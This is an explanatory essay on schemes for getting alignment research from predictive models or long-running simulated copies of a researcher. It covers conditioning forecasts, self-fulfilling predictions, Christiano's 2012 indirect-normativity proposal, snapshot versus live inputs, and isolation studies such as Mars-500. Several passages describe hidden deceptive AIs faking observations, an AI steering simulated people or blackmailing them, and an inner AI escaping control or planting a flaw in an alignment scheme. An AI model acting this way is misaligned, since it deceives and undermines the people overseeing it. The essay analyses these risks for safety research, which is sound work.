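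If *m* is 0.1%, conditioning on an observation with a probability of 10% raises the chance of a hidden AI to only about 1%. An observation with a probability of 0.1% raises it to 50%, and one with a probability of one in a million raises it to 99.9%. So *m* limits how improbable a condition can safely be. If the AI would fake the observation only one time in a thousand, the engineers could safely use conditions a thousand times less likely.

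The 20-day weather pattern is different because a deceptive AI is no more likely to produce it than nature is. The chance of a hidden AI therefore stays at 0.1%, even though the pattern is a one-in-a-million event. An observation raises that chance only to the extent that it is more likely with a deceptive AI than without one. The number of bits is a good guide to the danger of conditioning on an alignment solution that appears overnight, which an AI might well have reason to fake, but a poor guide to the danger of conditioning on the weather.

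The commenter also considered a more useful weather pattern, one that keeps certain voters at home and leads to the election of politicians who regulate AI tightly. Each day's weather would be plausible, but the result is so convenient that it might raise the model's probability that an AI arranged it. The commenter accepted this risk. They proposed testing whether a set of conditions reduces the probability of a dangerous AI faster than it reduces the probability of the world as a whole.

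### Safer conditions

Hubinger and colleagues recommend forecasting people who do difficult work in a world without powerful AI. They suggest conditioning on events that would slow AI down without being too far-fetched, such as a disaster at the chip factories, a solar flare or a collapse in investment. They also consider a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to carry on. Engineers could add the condition that the field has agreed on a relatively safe way to build AI, so that any AI in the forecast would be more likely to be safe.

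They also advise engineers not to ask for more than the model can deliver. Engineers could try conditions in order from most to least likely and stop when the answers stop improving, because less likely conditions would then add danger without adding ability. With careful conditioning, they hope to get whatever a group of highly capable people could do under perfect circumstances in a reasonable period, which they suggest is about five years. A designer who wants a thousand years of work would need another method. They hope the five years of work would help align the next generation of models.

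Many models may not forecast the future. When Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 for future text, it seemed to produce what someone today would write under a false date. A related model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, even if it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. An article "from 2050" by such a model would contain neither AI nor research from 2050. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its true date and source, so that engineers can request text from a particular website on a particular future day.

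### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People will read the forecast and act on it, so the model's output affects the future it has to predict. Suppose the researcher is equally likely to pursue approach A or B. If she never saw the forecast, a prediction of either would be right half the time. But suppose that reading that her future self succeeded with one approach makes her 90% likely to pursue it. Either forecast would then be right 90% of the time, and that accuracy wouldn't show which approach is better.

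Let *f*(*x*) be what happens after people read forecast *x*. The forecast is self-consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*, which makes *x* a fixed point of *f*. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, investors sell because of the prediction, and the market falls. There may be several fixed points, and a model that optimizes for accuracy has an incentive to choose the one that makes the world easiest to predict. That world could be very bad, such as one in which people have died and their behavior no longer has to be predicted.

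Training on historical data doesn't determine whether a model will behave this way. The model's predictions never influenced that data, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for taking its influence into account.

One proposed remedy is for people to commit in advance to letting a random number decide whether they read the output. The engineers then condition the model on a number that means nobody will read it. An AI can't influence a truly random number, although the model may assign some probability to the number not being random. A harder problem is that other predictive models would still exist. As a commenter on johnswentworth's post noted, if everyone ignores GPT-12, the future will depend on GPT-13. A model that predicts similar models may also use their outputs to predict its own. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the forecast world should contain no powerful AI at all,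 not just no malign AI.

Researchers have since revised these ideas. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having predictors compete in a zero-sum game. If a predictor's score depends only on how far it beats a rival, it gains nothing from making the world easier for both of them to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes asking a model for a probability on the assumption that someone deletes the answer immediately. If that assumption is inconsistent with the model's data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. A second copy of the model would therefore judge whether showing people the first copy's answer could cause harm.

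Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and try to train a predictor with no stake in the effects of its predictions. The training data stays fixed, and nothing that happens after people read a prediction affects training. They also distinguish between a statement being true and someone having written it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through goals of its own. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or human misuse, and they have not yet built the system that would label the data.

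A disinterested predictor would have no reason to steer the researcher towards A or B, but it could still give an honest forecast of a 2050 article written by a dishonest AI. Since an honest forecast can therefore contain false claims, it would be better for her employer to ask how likely an alignment scheme is to work than what she will publish about it.

### How well models forecast research

Several recent studies test forecasts of research directly, over months instead of decades. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the earlier papers that had most influenced a new AI paper and asked them to write its title and abstract. GPT-5 then scored each attempt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real ones. GPT-5's own attempts averaged 5.6, or 5.9 when it could also search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the influential papers scored 4.3. GPT-5 therefore did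 better than copying, but it had been told which papers mattered, which is a large part of having the idea.

Ajith and colleagues also had models generate a year's worth of papers, including the choice of collaborators and earlier work. The generated papers were less varied and less novel than those people wrote in the same period. That is a bad sign for someone who wants a breakthrough, because a model that predicts likely papers can easily miss a surprising one.

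Training can improve such forecasts. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on papers from 2024 and compared their proposals with papers from 2025. The best model's score for resemblance to later work rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Experts then compared 60 of its proposals with ones derived from published papers, and preferred each kind in 25 cases. But each proposal started from a research question taken from a later paper, so the model didn't have to work out what was worth asking.

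Forecasts can also score well by being vague. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for five ideas about where a field would go over roughly the next four months. Given a short summary of recent work, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B had at least one idea that matched a later paper in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. But the small model's ideas were broader, and a broad idea matches more papers. For example, a forecast that someone will improve medical image analysis is almost sure to come true, but it would be no use to a researcher in that field.

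Longer forecasts are harder to test, since nobody can yet check a predicted article from 2050. Developers can instead train a model only on old text and test it on later events. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. They measured how surprising descriptions of later events were to the model. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, the surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the prediction errors of several such models begin to rise shortly before their cutoff dates and are higher afterwards. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's output describes 2026 as a world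 of steamships and railways and expresses doubt that there will be a second world war. A larger model would presumably do better, but a model asked for the alignment research of 2120 could be just as wrong without anyone noticing.

Models of this kind also come closest so far to another suggestion from Hubinger and colleagues, which is to train on data up to some past date and forecast only as far as the present. With an earlier date, the model has less reason to predict that a superintelligence already exists, so *m* is smaller and the engineers can use less likely conditions. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that prompting a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned later, so the engineers can't rely on prompting a current model for the same effect. Talkie's developers even avoided modern text-recognition models when they digitised old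 pages, because those models can insert present-day facts.

A model whose training data ends in 1930 is safe from deceptive AI in this sense, but the data would include nothing about computers, so the model could hardly contribute to alignment. Data up to 2015 would include some alignment research, and the engineers could ask the model what researchers might have found by 2026 if they had worked on different things. That would give the researcher at most eleven years of someone else's work, from a model trained on much less text.

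## Equipping the simulated environment

Engineers who run a copy of the researcher, rather than prompt a predictive model, choose what to put in the copy's room. Those choices can matter more than centuries of extra time, as they did for the copy without an internet connection.

| Equipment | What the copy can't do without it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reference library | Answer questions that turn on recorded facts; it also has to rediscover known theorems | Errors and gaps that the copy has no means of checking |
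| Live internet | Learn about anything that happens after the library's date | Someone outside can influence the copy by choosing what it reads |
| Computers | Finish calculations that are too long or too error-prone to do by hand | The copy may build an AI that it can't control |
| Laboratory | Answer questions about nature that known theory leaves open | A simulated laboratory gives wrong results wherever its rules are wrong, and a real one is another live connection |
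| Colleagues | Solve problems that need a second kind of expertise, or catch mistakes that it can't see itself | Copies share its blind spots, while other people bring their own aims |
| Good living conditions | Work well for long, though no problem strictly requires them | Comforts may take the place of work |

A library is the cheapest item to provide because storage costs so little, but the copy could read only a small part of a large one. At two hours a paper, it could read a million papers in its two million working hours if it did nothing else, and scholars have published well over a hundred million. The copy would gain more from a good search tool than from a larger collection.

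Computers are hard to supply because they have to keep up with the copy. A modern processor's clock ticks about four billion times a second. To a copy running at ten thousand times normal speed, it would seem to tick 400,000 times a second, which is slower than a home computer of the late 1970s. Ten thousand processors would seem to the copy like one modern processor, but only for work that can be split among them. If a calculation's steps have to run in order, the designer could pause the copy until the result is ready. The copy wouldn't notice the pause, though people outside would still have to wait for the calculation to finish.

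The designer has to make many small choices about the copy's living conditions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that its author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, and that anyone else chosen for the simulation would probably have favourite conditions too. To let the copy go for a walk, the designer has to simulate a body that sends the right signals to the brain, and somewhere to walk. As with hunger, these choices matter most if the copy is going to settle values. If the copy is given a stated problem instead, the designer can ask the researcher what her best working days are like and reproduce them.

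### Christiano's person and unlimited computer

Christiano published his proposal on the blog *Ordinary Ideas* in April 2012. He wanted to define a goal precisely enough that an AI could pursue it, even though nobody could ever run the computation that the definition describes. The definition consists of a person, an environment and an output.

To define the person, engineers first make detailed recordings of a real human brain. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's book, describes the virtual human as the simplest system that would match those recordings. In a simplified form, let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the inputs that reached the brain, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on its recorded responses. The person is then:

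*H* = the shortest program *q* for which *q*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i*

Once we have *H*, we can ask how it would respond to inputs that the real person never received.

The word "shortest" is essential because infinitely many programs match any set of recordings. One of them stores the recordings in a table and outputs nonsense for every other input. The table grows with the recordings, while a program that works like the brain stays the same length. If a full description of the brain takes 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, the recordings would have to contain more information than that before the brain-like program became shorter than the table.

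The big advantage of this method over ordinary emulation is that nobody has to know how neurons work. If the recordings are rich enough, the shortest program that matches them should include the rules by which the brain thinks and learns. But recordings of a single afternoon would contain little evidence of slow learning, so the shortest match might be a mind that never learns. No computer could search through all the possible programs, so the design also relies on an outer AI that can estimate what the search would find.

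The environment is a computer with no limit on its time or memory. One reader worried that specifying such a machine safely might be as hard as building a safe AI, because the machine might alter the person to make explaining things easier. Christiano replied that he meant something simpler, such as the mathematical definition of a Turing machine or a formal description of Python with unlimited memory. Such a machine has no aims and only runs what the person types.

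The simulation can still fail if the person accidentally starts a program that never ends, because they would wait forever and produce no output. Christiano suggested stopping any program that runs for more than, say, a million years, at least while the person is getting started. He didn't want a permanent limit, since the person may eventually need computations of any length. Another reader suggested adding an instruction that reports whether a given program will ever finish. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do this for every program, but a hypothetical computer doesn't have to be one that anybody could build.

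The third part is the output. According to *Superintelligence 21*, the virtual human would report his value function. In the 2012 discussion, Christiano described a simpler output, a single number that the outer AI tries to maximize.

An AI could affect this number even though the program takes no input and always gives the same result, because the people inside have unlimited computing power and can work out what an AI with this goal would do in our world. If they output a high number only when that AI behaves well, it can get a high number only by behaving well. Similarly, if an examiner could predict a student's answers perfectly and marked the exam the night before, a student who answered well would still get a good mark.

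### Starting alone at a keyboard

A reader objected that a person shut in a box with one question for a hundred years might grow resentful and give a bad answer. Christiano replied that one of the first things the person would probably do with an unlimited computer is create an extremely pleasant place to work. They could also create a community from emulations of themselves or other people, or from people they found in simulations of worlds like Earth.

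To get the community from simulated worlds, the person could run every possible set of simple physical laws, look for a planet with the right continents and history, and copy people from it. This computer can handle the enormous amount of computation that takes, but the search may be a moral problem because it would create some worlds full of terrible suffering. One reader thought no decent person would carry it out.

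Another weakness is that the person makes the first decisions alone, in the worst conditions of the whole run, and everything later depends on those decisions. Someone who begins by creating three friends may end up with a very different society from someone who begins by creating a government. A reader warned that the process could be chaotic, with small early choices leading to large later differences, and that creating one's surroundings from nothing might change a person's character.

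If the designer supplies the pleasant room and the colleagues instead, the definition gets longer and the designer must make choices that Christiano left to the person. That tradeoff is worthwhile for the researcher's problem, because her employer needs an alignment scheme within six weeks and has no reason to make her copy spend its first fifty years designing a village.

An unlimited computer also makes it obvious that the situation is hypothetical. Christiano thought that someone who realised this might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. He later described a related worry, which he called minor, that people in the 2012 version would be in circumstances so unlike ours that they might reach conclusions we wouldn't. In a newer version, the AI asks about humans who live in the real world under its protection. Ideally their lives would be so ordinary that none of them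 would suspect they were helping to define the AI's goal.

### The insulated goal-program

The insulated goal-program, which dates from 2022, divides the work differently. Some engineers build a very capable AI whose only goal is to run an exact program. Others write the program, which should lead to something good when it runs. Because of its goal, the AI has no reason to alter the program or spend computing power on other versions, so the program's writers don't have to defend it against the AI. They can insulate it further by making it deterministic, so it goes through the same steps wherever it runs.

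The price is enormous. An AI that cares only about running the program would be expected to turn everything within reach, including the Earth, into computers for that purpose. The proposal's author accepts this and hopes that people, or at least their values, will survive inside the program. The researcher's employer presumably would not. But a designer can use the proposal's list of components without giving any AI such a goal:

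- Uploaded people, who can judge whether a situation is good or, if they are alignment researchers, continue their work.
- "Elves", the author's name for neural networks or other software that roughly represent human values or skills, in case emulation is unavailable or too dangerous.
- Shared workspaces, from a programming system to a full three-dimensional world.
- A copy of as much of the internet as possible.
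- A simulation of Earth, from which to obtain researchers without scanning anyone's brain.
- Program searches, which go through possible programs looking for ones that meet some test.
- Observer programs, which let a person or an elf inspect another computation and perhaps edit it.
- Places where people could live well for a very long time.

The simplest combination is a group of uploaded researchers with as much time as they need. In another, elves use a copy of the internet to try to reconstruct particular people from what those people wrote, and the reconstructed people then work on alignment. In either case, a second group could watch from a level above and change the plan or stop it.

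Engineers can build and test many of these components separately, although nobody can run Christiano's definition to test it. For example, they could give living researchers a shared workspace for a month and fix whatever the researchers found annoying.

A commenter who had once favoured a similar design gave two reasons why it doesn't yet work. One was Porter's point that human-level AI will probably arrive before anyone can upload a person. The other was that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of running a program, or how the program should pass on any goals it works out. Another commenter disagreed with part of this and pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents in which an agent's goals can be directly about which programs run. That would be an answer in theory, but engineers would still have to train a real system to have such a goal.

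### Why a program might take no input

Whoever writes the goal-program would like it to receive one input, the state of the world before the AI changes anything. Even a single input is a compromise between giving the copy information and protecting it from influence.

In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, one reader feared that the outer AI would get the simulated people to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Another replied that the program should take no input, so that the AI can't control it. He compared this to the problem of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, except that here the people are in the box and have to keep the AI out.

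A designer who allows a live connection can check whether documents are genuine, for example if every laboratory signs its reports with a cryptographic key. But someone who controls the connection can still give the copy a false picture by delivering the reports that favour one approach and withholding those that favour another. If the connection carries 40 items, each of which can be delivered or withheld, there are about a trillion possible reading lists, and an outer AI that could predict the copy well might search them for one that leads to the answer it wants. The researcher's employer or a rival laboratory could try the same thing less skilfully.

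The designer can make selection harder by fixing the rule for deliveries in advance. For example, the copy might receive everything a certain journal publishes, with the pages numbered so that it would notice a gap. But this doesn't stop anyone from influencing what the journal publishes.

Christiano saw the no-input rule as temporary. He expected the people inside to accept input from the outer AI once they were capable enough, for instance by simulating it and watching it reason about them, because that is how they would control it. His critic replied that the AI should influence how well the goal is met but never the people working out what the goal is. The distinction is sound, but someone who studies an AI closely enough to reward it can hardly avoid learning from it, and a clever AI might exploit that.

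Removing the cable doesn't remove all outside influence, because the copy can still imagine or simulate minds outside, and what it finds may change its decisions. A commenter in *an argument against indirect normativity* describes how a remote party could take over an AI by blackmail. The blackmailer works out how the AI would respond to a threat, and makes the threat only if the AI would give in. According to the commenter, this could happen to many kinds of AI, whether or not they use indirect normativity, and nobody yet knew how to describe a situation in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer. A person with unlimited computing power could become a victim by modelling the blackmailer too accurately. The danger is much smaller in an ordinary office with a modest computer, because the copy couldn't model a superintelligence well enough to receive its threats.

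### A snapshot or a live feed

Designers usually compromise by giving the copy a snapshot, a collection of information that stops at a fixed date. Nobody can change it in response to what the copy does. Someone could tamper with it beforehand, but the designer can have others inspect it before the run.

The other laboratory's report was one example of something a snapshot can't supply. To test for such cases in general, let *D* be everything in the snapshot and *F* a yes-or-no question about the world. If the answer to *F* is "yes" in one possible world that fits all of *D* and "no" in another, then nobody can settle *F* from *D* alone, even with Christiano's unlimited computer. The person could simulate every world that fits the records, but would find some in which the other laboratory's test caught the fault and some in which it didn't.

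The unanswerable questions include any that depend on later chance events or choices, but many are about the past. If a witness never told anyone what she saw, the copy can't look it up. Nor can it calculate a quantity that theory doesn't determine and nobody has measured. In 1964, Peter Higgs and several other physicists worked out a theory that implied a new particle. The theory doesn't determine the particle's mass, which physicists measured only in 2012, using a 27-kilometre collider. A copy of Higgs with a 1964 library and a thousand years might have worked out a great deal of later physics, but it couldn't have found the mass by thinking.

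A better snapshot sometimes helps only a little. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A snapshot of the atmosphere that was a thousand times more accurate would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer, because errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings.

A live feed gives a fast copy very few new facts. The researcher's copy lives through its thousand years in 37 days, so a daily newspaper would reach it once every 27 years of its own time. If the designer loads a complete library on the morning of the run, the feed adds hardly anything. The copy that couldn't read last week's report had a month-old library because its brain scan was a month old, and the designer could have fixed that by updating the library.

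A live connection is more useful for asking questions than for reading the news. The copy could ask an engineer to look inside a particular machine, or ask a colleague why she abandoned an approach in 2019. Nobody knows in advance which questions will matter, so a snapshot can't include all the answers. But the copy has to wait a long time for each answer, and the person who answers gains some influence over the copy.

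The copy can work around some missing facts by giving a conditional answer, such as "if the test caught the fault, use scheme A, and otherwise use scheme B". People outside supply the fact after the copy has finished, so it can't influence the copy. With 20 unknown yes-or-no facts there are more than a million cases, too many to discuss separately, but the copy could write a general rule or a program that covers them. The reader who argued for the no-input rule made a similar point about values. He thought a sealed program couldn't describe everything that matters, so the answer had to include the process of making observations. Conditional answers work only if the copy thinks of the right questions, so they can't plan for discoveries it never imagined.

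### An unsafe AI inside the simulation

Someone with a powerful computer and a hard problem will be tempted to build an AI to help. The researcher's copy would then face the same danger as her employer outside the simulation, and nobody could step in to help if the simulation takes no input.

Unlimited computing power makes the danger worse, because the copy could create a powerful AI without understanding it. The copy could try every program up to a million characters long and keep the one that does best on a set of research problems. A similar search for a proof is harmless because a proof doesn't do anything, but a program that excels at research may make plans and may have goals that the test never revealed. The goal-program's author calls such programs "demons" and advises anyone who uses a search to avoid them or make their output safe first. A simulation of Earth carries the same risk,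 since its inhabitants may build AI too.

An AI inside the simulation can't reach the outside world directly, but it could do so through the copy's answer. In Christiano's design, an inner AI that wrote the answer would gain control of the outer AI. If the answer is an alignment scheme, the inner AI could include a flaw that nobody notices until her employer uses the scheme.

A long run also turns small risks into large ones. Suppose the copy does one experiment a month with a new AI system, and each experiment has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a system that escapes the copy's control. The total risk is about 5% over a forty-year career and about 70% over a thousand years. The copy would presumably learn from near misses, but it would probably also try more ambitious systems over time.

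The designer can reduce the risk by restricting what the computer can do. A machine that checks proofs, does arithmetic and searches the library is useful for a great deal of mathematics and leaves little room for an AI to develop. The designer could also forbid the copy to train models above a certain size, and have the simulation enforce the rule in case the copy changes its mind after 500 years. How much these restrictions hinder the work depends on the problem. A number theorist might never notice them, but someone who studies how large models behave would be unable to do her experiments.

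### How Andrew Wiles worked

Nobody has equipped an actual simulation of a person, but a few people have spent years working alone on one problem. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is the best-known example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles worked on it in near secrecy from 1986 to 1993, mostly with pencil and paper in an attic study at his home in Princeton.

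Wiles built on earlier work. In the mid-1980s, Gerhard Frey had suggested that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve, a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation, that contradicted a conjecture from the 1950s. The conjecture connects elliptic curves with highly symmetrical functions called modular forms. Jean-Pierre Serre made most of Frey's argument precise, and Kenneth Ribet proved the missing part in 1986. After that, proving the conjecture for a large enough class of curves would also prove Fermat's theorem. Wiles began work when he heard about Ribet's result.

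Wiles kept using other people's work during his seven years of secrecy. Barry Mazur's theory of how certain algebraic objects can vary, published in 1989, gave him a framework. At a conference in 1991, his former supervisor, John Coates, told him about a new method by Matthias Flach that built on work by Victor Kolyvagin. Wiles spent much of the next two years extending it. In May 1993, a sentence in one of Mazur's papers reminded him of a nineteenth-century construction, which he used to handle the last remaining cases.

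Wiles therefore worked privately but not in isolation. A library from the summer of 1986 would have contained neither Mazur's theory nor Flach's method. All of this mathematics follows from what people already knew, so a copy of Wiles with that library could in principle have worked it out, but it might have needed decades. A live connection to the outside world would hardly have helped, because at ten thousand times normal speed his seven years would have taken about six hours, and Flach's method was still years away.

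In January 1993, Wiles told a Princeton colleague, Nicholas Katz, about the proof. He presented part of it to Katz in lectures that they disguised as a graduate course. The students soon stopped coming, but Katz stayed and noticed no errors. Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge that June. When he submitted the manuscript, the editor divided it among six referees, and Katz took a long chapter that included Wiles's extension of Flach's method. Katz went through it line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't follow a step. Wiles could answer most of his questions quickly, but in August Katz asked about a step that needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and Wiles hadn't established one.

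Katz had heard much of this argument in the lectures and missed the gap, then found it when he had to justify each line to himself. Wiles had missed it for longer. A copy of Wiles would probably have been a worse checker than Katz, because the same steps would have seemed obvious to it. An isolated copy might have come out of the simulation in 1993 believing a proof that didn't work.

Wiles tried to repair the gap alone for several months. In January 1994, Richard Taylor, a former student of his, joined him in Princeton. They tried to repair the extension of Flach's method, then tried another approach, but neither had worked by the end of August. Taylor still wasn't convinced that the first approach was hopeless, so Wiles decided to take one last look at it, if only to explain exactly why it failed. On 19 September he saw that the reason it failed showed him how to make an approach he had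 abandoned years before work. He and Taylor supplied the missing step in a joint paper, which appeared in 1995 alongside Wiles's main paper. Taylor's contribution was partly technical, but he also disagreed with Wiles about whether the first approach was hopeless, which a copy of Wiles would have been less likely to do.

### What a mathematical problem needs

For a problem like this one, the case suggests a short list of equipment:

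- A library that is complete up to the day of the run, including old papers and unpublished drafts.
- Something to write on, and a way to find notes on approaches abandoned years earlier.
- A checker who did not write the proof and has to justify every line.
- At least one colleague with different training, who can join when the first person is stuck.

The list contains no laboratory, no live internet and no powerful computer. The designer could replace the human checker with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof assistant would have rejected Wiles's argument while it lacked the limit. Writing a proof in such detail can take far longer than writing it for people, but a copy with a thousand years has time for that. Taylor is harder to replace. The designer could simulate a second person, or have two copies study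 different fields for thirty years before they meet.

One case can't show that all of these items are necessary, and some mathematicians have proved important theorems almost alone. But a designer who left out the checker would be relying on the copy to avoid the kind of mistake Wiles made after seven years of careful work.

### What an empirical problem adds

An empirical problem requires everything on that list, plus a way to observe or test the thing being studied. During the two-week test of the coating in salt water, the designer should pause the copy so that it doesn't spend centuries waiting. Six weeks leave time for at most three such tests in a row, however fast the copy thinks.

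The copy can learn more from those three rounds if it runs many tests at once. If it is looking for the best concentration of one ingredient, a hundred parallel tests can narrow the range a hundredfold. Three such rounds would narrow it a millionfold, far more than three single tests could. The copy can use its extra centuries to plan the experiments and interpret the results. But sending requests and receiving results requires a live connection, so the designer has to accept the risk of influence. A narrow connection is safer than the internet. For example, the copy might be allowed to send only a list of concentrations and receive only a list of numbers from the laboratory.

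Unlike salt water, the AI system that worries the researcher is a program, so her employer can put an exact copy of it inside the simulated environment. The simulated researcher could then test the real system without any connection to the outside. She could run it on a million invented situations, or change its internals and see what happens. She still couldn't find out how it would behave among millions of real users, or how people might try to misuse it, beyond what the library recorded.

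This would be the most useful item in her laboratory, but it would also expose her to a possibly unsafe AI from the first day. If she talks to it freely, it has a thousand years to persuade her of something. The designer could restrict her to tests that return a score or a short log, at least until she can reliably tell whether the system is deceiving her. The designer might instead lock the system in an archive and let her decide when to open it, but she could make that decision six hundred years in, when she may have become a different person.

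## Keeping judgement and values steady over a long run

The employer chose the researcher for the judgement she had on the day of the scan. If her copy decides in year 600 whether to open an archive that contains an unsafe AI, the copy will use whatever judgement it has by then. It may also have stopped caring about the problem, or want something else from the answer.

### Spite, pleasure and self-interest

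In the 2012 discussion, the reader who worried that someone shut in a box would grow resentful also thought the person might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. A faithful copy would react the same way.

The reader saw no easy fix. A designer can't just cut out the parts of the brain that produce boredom and resentment. Entertainment might distract the person from the question or change their values. If the simulation ends as soon as the person answers, they may think about their approaching death instead of the question, and they have a reason to put off answering.

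The pleasant workplace and company that Christiano suggested would solve the problem of the box but make distraction more likely. The discussion turned to "wireheading", which means producing pleasure directly instead of doing the things that normally bring it. It could begin with an innocent wish for an attractive companion and get worse. Someone with endless time and every available pleasure would also have little reason to start work today.

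Laziness alone would be tolerable in the researcher's copy, because it could waste 900 years and still do 100 years of work. It would be much worse if the copy stopped wanting to solve the problem, especially if it kept writing reports.

The copy's circumstances could also change its values without making it unhappy. Christiano worried about people who learn that they are hypothetical, and a reader asked what would happen if human values turn out to be largely selfish. The simulated people would presumably realise this and have the outer AI look after them instead of the biological humans. The researcher's copy could reach a similar view while reasoning normally, because its interest in having someone keep the computer on differs from her interest in surviving the next six weeks.

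In Christiano's design, the founder of the simulated society would have to resist all this with nobody to check their values at first. Partly for that reason, one reader thought the job was too much for one person. An employer can supply trained colleagues from the start, but then has to work out what keeps a small society stable for centuries.

### What isolation has done to people

The longest simulated space mission, Mars-500, gives some evidence about confinement. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, followed six men who lived in a sealed facility in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. The project imitated a flight to Mars, with delayed messages for most of the journey and a simulated landing. Three space agencies had selected healthy volunteers aged 27 to 38 and trained them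 together. Every week the men answered questionnaires about mood, stress and conflict, and took short alertness tests. Wrist monitors recorded their movement throughout.

All six completed the mission without a psychiatric emergency, but they reacted very differently:

- Two men showed no behavioural disturbance and reported no distress.
- One reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks, though they amounted to mild or moderate depression in only 8 of 74.
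- One developed worsening insomnia, averaged about six and a half hours of sleep, and accounted for 64% of the crew's lapses on the alertness tests.
- One drifted onto a 25-hour day, and another began sleeping in two parts. For a fifth of the mission, these two were asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or the reverse.

The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 with one another. Most of these reports came from the man with depressive symptoms and the man with insomnia. Resentment towards the people outside could be a bigger problem for a simulated person, who depends on them completely and may be unable to reach them.

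More than half of the variation in the men's ratings came from stable differences between them. Most of the reactions appeared fairly early and then persisted. Basner and colleagues therefore think a much shorter test might reveal who is vulnerable. A designer could run copies of several candidates for a trial year, which takes under an hour at ten thousand times normal speed, and keep the ones who cope well.

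The designer shouldn't rely on asking the copies how they feel. Before the mission, the man who later reported depression had scored lowest on a test of how much people tend to present themselves favourably. The others may have suffered less than he did, or they may just have been less willing to admit it.

Shorter confinement seems to do less harm. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that a 105-day pilot for Mars-500 left the crew's reported stress, stress hormones and sleep patterns unchanged. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* reports that the men on the longer Mars-500 mission took longer to fall asleep once their confinement began, and still did after it ended.

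Preparation may also matter. In an earlier 240-day Moscow study, one participant left on day 63 of the mission, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's celebration. The crews had not known each other or trained together beforehand.

Antarctic winter crews face similar monotony, isolation and unusual daylight, along with real danger. Space agencies study them for this reason, but Basner and colleagues note that Antarctic stays usually last no more than a year and that the crews may differ from space crews in size and make-up.

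A thousand years is about 700 times as long as Mars-500. The six men also knew when they would get out, received pay and public attention, and could leave whenever they wanted. Nobody can infer from their experience how a person would feel after 170 years, let alone a thousand. The weekly questionnaires covered mood and conflict, so they don't show whether the men's values changed. But a designer can give a simulated person far better conditions than a sealed metal facility, so the comparison could exaggerate some of the dangers.

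### Drift and learning

Suppose the researcher's copy starts out wanting to build an AI that obeys her employer, and by year 200 it thinks such an AI would be a disaster. The copy may have discovered something important, or it may have talked itself into a bad idea. The change counts as value drift if the researcher wouldn't have endorsed it at the start, but she hadn't heard the copy's argument then and might have accepted it if she had.

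Carlsmith examines this problem in a criticism of the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she considers it brainwashing, but afterwards she would think she had learned a better way to live.

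If the later reader decides which changes count as learning, almost any change will, because competent brainwashing would make its victim approve of it. If the earlier reader decides, she may reject things she would benefit from knowing. We could ask an idealised version of her instead, but someone would have to choose how to idealise her, which is the question we started with.

Adding more thinkers doesn't remove the difficulty. Carlsmith considers defining a person's values as what ten copies of that person would want after a thousand years of thought, with each step in their reasoning approved by another ten copies who also get a thousand years. He asks why we should stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years. The result might also depend on which books the copies happened to read first. He doubts that any one procedure has special authority, so people still have to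 choose which ones to trust. He would willingly defer to a better-informed version of himself at first, but less willingly as that version became harder to understand.

One test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a pattern of pixels could make the copy believe anything at all, the copy's new belief is suspect. Carlsmith offers a counterexample: people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few of us consider that a corruption of their values. The test also misses harmful ideas that are persuasive because of what they claim.

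People can also lose a value without hearing any argument against it. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes someone who tries to make their moral views consistent and stops when they no longer feel any urge to change them. The values they end up with may have little to do with the ones they started with. For example, balancing the preservation of cultures against individual freedom is hard, and dropping one of them is much easier. A person who drops one may reach a stable set of values sooner, and then have no reason to restore the one they dropped. A commenter on the essay thought this had happened in the West to the duty to honour one's ancestors, which people found burdensome and gradually neglected.

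In a later discussion, another commenter argued that making a rigorous case that a system is safe from drift requires a deep understanding of how to judge philosophical arguments. That seems right for a copy whose job is to settle values, and nobody has such an understanding.

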